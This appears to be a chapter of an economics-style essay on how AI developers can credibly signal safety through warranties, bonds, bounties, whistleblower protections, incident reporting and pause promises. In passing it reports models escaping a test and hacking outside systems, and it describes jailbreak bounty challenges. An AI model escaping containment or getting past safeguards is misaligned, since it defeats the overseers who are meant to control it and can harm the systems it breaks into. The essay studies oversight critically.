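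CSET counts a signal as costly if the sender would lose something by backing down. This test is looser than separation, because safe and unsafe firms might lose the same amount. For example, DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on its model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. Giving up those sales was probably expensive, which is some evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice revenue for safety. But selected partners still got access, and outsiders learned nothing from the sacrifice about how safely Anthropic used the model internally.

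### Warranties, indemnities and bonds

Grossman also applied his disclosure argument to warranties. A seller whose product rarely fails can promise full compensation at little cost, so buyers infer that a seller who promises less expects more failures.

Suppose a safe refund agent wrongly pays out $5,000 a year and an unsafe one $60,000, and a retailer will pay an extra $20,000 a year for an agent it believes is safe. If a warranty covered every wrong refund, the safe agent's seller would end up $15,000 ahead and the unsafe agent's seller $40,000 behind, so only the first would offer it. If the warranty were capped at $10,000 a year, the unsafe agent's seller would end up $10,000 ahead and would offer it too. Buyers should therefore check the cap before treating a warranty as evidence of safety.

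A retailer that gets all its money back under a full warranty has little reason to watch the agent. Sellers therefore make the buyer bear part of the loss or meet certain conditions, but an unsafe seller can use the same conditions to avoid paying.

The promises AI companies make are mostly about intellectual property. Under their standard business terms in 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to defend customers against claims that a model or its output infringed a copyright. OpenAI's protection for output did not apply if the customer ignored safety features, altered the output or had reason to know that it infringed. Anthropic excluded claims that arose from the customer's own inputs or modifications. Neither indemnity covered the harm caused when an agent paid an impostor or gave dangerous advice.

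Even on copyright, these indemnities are a weak signal, because a promise to protect customers costs a developer little if the victims would sue the developer anyway. Anthropic introduced its indemnity in January 2024, and in 2025 it agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors had sued Anthropic, not its customers, so the indemnity added nothing to what Anthropic paid.

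A bond is harder to evade because the deployer hands over the money in advance. Suppose the refund company deposits a sum with a trustee and forfeits it if its agent fails seriously. A safe agent has a 2% chance of failing this way each year, and an unsafe one has a 10% chance. If buyers' trust is worth $60,000 a year, any bond between $600,000 and $3 million is worth posting for a company with a safe agent but not for one with an unsafe agent.

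That calculation leaves out the cost of tying up the money. If a large company can borrow at 5% and a start-up at 20%, a bond costs an unsafe large company 15% of its value each year (10% in expected forfeits and 5% in interest) and a safe start-up 22% (2% and 20%). The unsafe large company will then post any bond that the safe start-up is willing to post. A specialist could post the bond for the start-up and charge a fee based on its risk, but as with insurance, the fee would reflect safety only if the specialist inspected the agent.

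Exempting rich companies would not solve this either. American coal companies must post bonds to pay for restoring the land they mine, but some states let large companies pledge their own finances instead. Three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these pledges outstanding.

Bonds also need a trigger that both sides can recognize. A trustee can confirm that an agent paid $10,000 to an impostor, but not that a frontier model has become misaligned.

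### Rewards for finding faults

An open bounty costs an unsafe firm more than a safe one because its system has more faults to find. If the refund company pays $10,000 for each new way of tricking its agent, three faults would cost it $30,000 and forty would cost it $400,000. An outside platform can run the programme and confirm that the company pays.

A bounty for finding a model's faults is too costly for an unsafe deployer to copy only if the deployer pays for every fault. In its 2025 bounty for GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got past the model's safeguards on all ten of the bounty's questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. These two prizes would have cost OpenAI at most $35,000, however many such weaknesses the model had. Participants had to be accepted by OpenAI and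 sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public could not count on hearing what they found.

OpenAI's main security bounty was larger, paying up to $100,000 for an exceptional finding in 2025, but it covered flaws in the company's software and excluded prompts that make a model misbehave. A buyer who hears that a company "has a bounty" could easily assume it covers both.

A company's report on a bounty is sometimes more informative than the prize. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a system meant to block questions about chemical weapons. It paid out $55,000 and reported that 339 people took part, four got through all eight levels, and one of those four found a universal method. Readers learned from the report roughly how much effort it took to defeat the system.

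An unclaimed prize means little without figures on how many testers tried to win it and how skilled they were. If each skilled tester has an independent 10% chance of finding a fault, thirty testers will all miss it only 4% of the time, but three will all miss it 73% of the time. A company that wants its prize to go unclaimed can admit few testers, pay badly, keep the rules vague or close the bounty whenever it likes. Rich companies also have an advantage, since $25,000 is trivial for a frontier laboratory but could be a month's wages for a start-up's engineers.

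### Staff who can speak

Employees know about the dropped tests and unrecorded near misses that assessors struggle to find. A hotline for reporting these problems costs almost nothing to set up, so its existence is no evidence of safety. Giving up the power to silence employees is harder for a firm with something to hide, because they could then reveal it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

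Anthropic has given up some of this power in writing. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to any of several recipients, at least one of whom does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The board gets an update every quarter. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

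The last promise is the most informative, because former employees can check it and have little reason to protect the company. Reports through the internal channel may never reach outsiders. Anthropic must tell the board about any confirmed report that involves a serious safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public.

California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Every large developer must have a channel, so having one does not distinguish one developer from another. But a company can't withdraw a legal protection when an employee says something inconvenient. An assessor could learn more by interviewing randomly chosen current and former employees about whether they had ever held back a concern.

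### Incident records

Companies that look for incidents find more of them, so an unsafe deployer can keep a clean record by not looking. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that their models had been involved in security incidents, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta's model had hacked an outside system after a testing company working with Meta misconfigured the test. These disclosures don't show that the three companies are more dangerous than one that has disclosed nothing.

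Suppose a careful company has 10 incidents in a year and notices 90% of them, while a careless one has 40 and notices 10%. If both report honestly, the careful company reports nine and the careless one four. An assessor could correct for this by staging 20 harmless incidents at each company. If the careful company noticed 18 and the careless one two, the assessor could divide each company's reported incidents by its detection rate and get the true totals of 10 and 40. This assumes that staged incidents are as easy to notice as real ones.

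Mandatory reporting removes the advantage of keeping quiet if concealing an incident is riskier than disclosing it. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, so regulators can use the reports to compare companies but buyers can't. The law also covers only the most serious incidents at the largest developers, so the refund company would not have to report its forty duplicate refunds.

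OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for common protocols for reporting incidents. Common definitions would help, because companies may label the same event differently, some as an "incident" and others as an "unexpected test result". A regulator should also record who noticed each incident first, because a company that learns about most of its incidents from outsiders probably has others that nobody has noticed.

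### Promises to stop

An unsafe firm would find it very hard to copy an enforced promise not to train or release a model above a stated level of risk, because it would have to stop more often and for longer than a safe firm. Without enforcement, it can make the promise and drop it later. Keeping the promise also becomes more expensive as AI becomes more profitable. A two-week delay costs about $8 million for a model that would earn $200 million a year, and about $770 million for one that would earn $20 billion. A company that made the promise sincerely may therefore abandon it as the cost rises.

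Anthropic made a promise like this in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy tied capability levels to the safeguards they would require. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the requirement that Anthropic pause regardless of what its rivals did.

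Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. For example, a RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company statement cited in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* also mentioned "heightened competition".

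The company's main argument is that a pause by one careful laboratory could leave the world less safe, because the least careful ones would then set the pace of development. That may well be true, but a reckless laboratory that didn't want to stop would make the same argument, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether a laboratory is careful.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations. One is when it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no rival will soon catch up. A firm would lose least by pausing then, so an unsafe firm could make the same promise and give up little. Another situation is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold, so outsiders could rarely prove a breach. It also says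 it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

A safety promise can improve a company's conduct for years and still be useless for telling which company will keep it under pressure. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all laboratories' safety promises worthless, which goes too far given these effects.

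Anthropic was not the only company to change its rules. It keeps a public list of its revisions (Anthropic, 2026), which makes its changes easier to find than most. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the latest of the changes below.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A rival's release could change the overall level of risk |
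| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main threat |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the unconditional promise to pause | Rivals, unclear tests and slow governments |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Required full risk reports to go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely |
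| August 2026 | OpenAI | Began rewriting its safety framework as a model approached the highest threshold | The framework, mostly from 2023, no longer suited its systems |

Some of these changes are reasonable, since a rule written in 2023 can be a bad one in 2026. But several came just as a rule was about to matter. For example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first applied the standard to a model.

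Companies also fell short of promises without rewriting them. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki, cites an August 2025 study of 16 companies in which compliance averaged 53% and OpenAI's was 83%. It also notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, which shows how much a promise can depend on a definition the company controls.

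OpenAI provides the best evidence on the other side. In early August 2026 it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and it slowed development as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Another of its models had recently escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its most advanced training, with one large training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the company's first such pause over safety.

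OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI had not applied this monitoring to the model that escaped, because it had underestimated that model.

The pause shows that an unenforced promise can sometimes bind a company, at real expense. It is weaker evidence that the promise would bind an unsafe company, because OpenAI judged for itself when Astra might have crossed the threshold and when its new safeguards were good enough, and after a public break-in it had other reasons to stop. Outsiders also had conflicting accounts of who was doing the judging. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks,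 and that OpenAI denied it. Both sides agreed that leaders in separate areas now handled the work.

A company that does not pause does not necessarily have lower standards than one that does. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic might have had better safeguards than OpenAI, less dangerous models or a more lenient rule for pausing.

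CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expected voluntary information-sharing with the government to become insufficient as transparency grew more costly. The same reasoning applies to pauses. In November OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to prove its safeguards before continuing, partly because a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

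The law already enforces some of these promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes under the law, and California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. That is far less than the $770 million that a two-week delay might cost, and the developer can still change the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic can change its voluntary policy even more easily, because its board can approve a new version that takes effect the day it is published.

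A company that wanted outsiders to believe its promise could agree to a long notice period. If any weakening took effect only after a year, the company could not drop a rule as soon as following it became a burden. It could also write the promise into contracts with large customers and owe them money if it broke the promise. Both commitments would be expensive for an unsafe firm to copy, but a safe firm would not need much money to make them.

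### When AI writes the evidence

AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to produce written evidence. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured what happened to one kind, the written proposals that workers submit with a price when they apply for short jobs on Freelancer.com. The study covered 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the job.

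Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, workers who spent longer on their proposals wrote better ones and were also more likely to do the job well. A proposal one standard deviation better helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. By 2024 this advantage had fallen to $14.85. The average proposal's score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals from the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took longer tended to score lower.

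The proposals also stopped predicting results, though employers were apparently still paying for the signal. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the link was almost exactly zero. That estimate comes from only 1,659 hires, but its margin of error, about half a percentage point either way, is small enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one.

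Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals conveyed no information and everything else stayed the same. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates from a model of the market before ChatGPT, not observed changes.

Readers may take detail in a safety policy or risk assessment as a sign of effort, as they might in a job proposal. But a language model could now write in an afternoon the tailored policies that DeepDelver's company did not take the time to write, even if no one intended to follow them. Detail and polish should therefore count for much less than they once did.

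Compliance documents may never have been as informative as job proposals were, because large companies could produce good paperwork cheaply long before AI. But compliance documents also contain claims that an assessor can check, and a false claim may have legal consequences. For example, AI makes it cheaper for a company to write that two people approve every large refund, but the company still has to employ those people for the claim to be true.

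Cheaper writing may even make honest firms spend more on it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows how this can happen in a model where AI helps weaker applicants most. Suppose a page of good safety documentation costs a careful company $1,000 and a careless one $3,000, and being taken for careful is worth $20,000. The careful company can distinguish itself with about seven pages, for roughly $7,000, because copying them would cost the careless company more than it would gain. If AI cuts the costs to $100 and $150 a page, the careful company needs about 133 pages, which cost $13,300. Companies would then produce longer reports that gave readers no more information than the short ones.

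One solution in Vaccari's model is evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. For the refund company, the assessor would write the attacks and watch the agent respond. If such trials are scarce, careful companies may still have to compete on paperwork, but enough trials would make the paperwork unnecessary. However, Vaccari found that adding trials can backfire, because AI providers may respond by changing their prices and selling to the weaker applicants instead.
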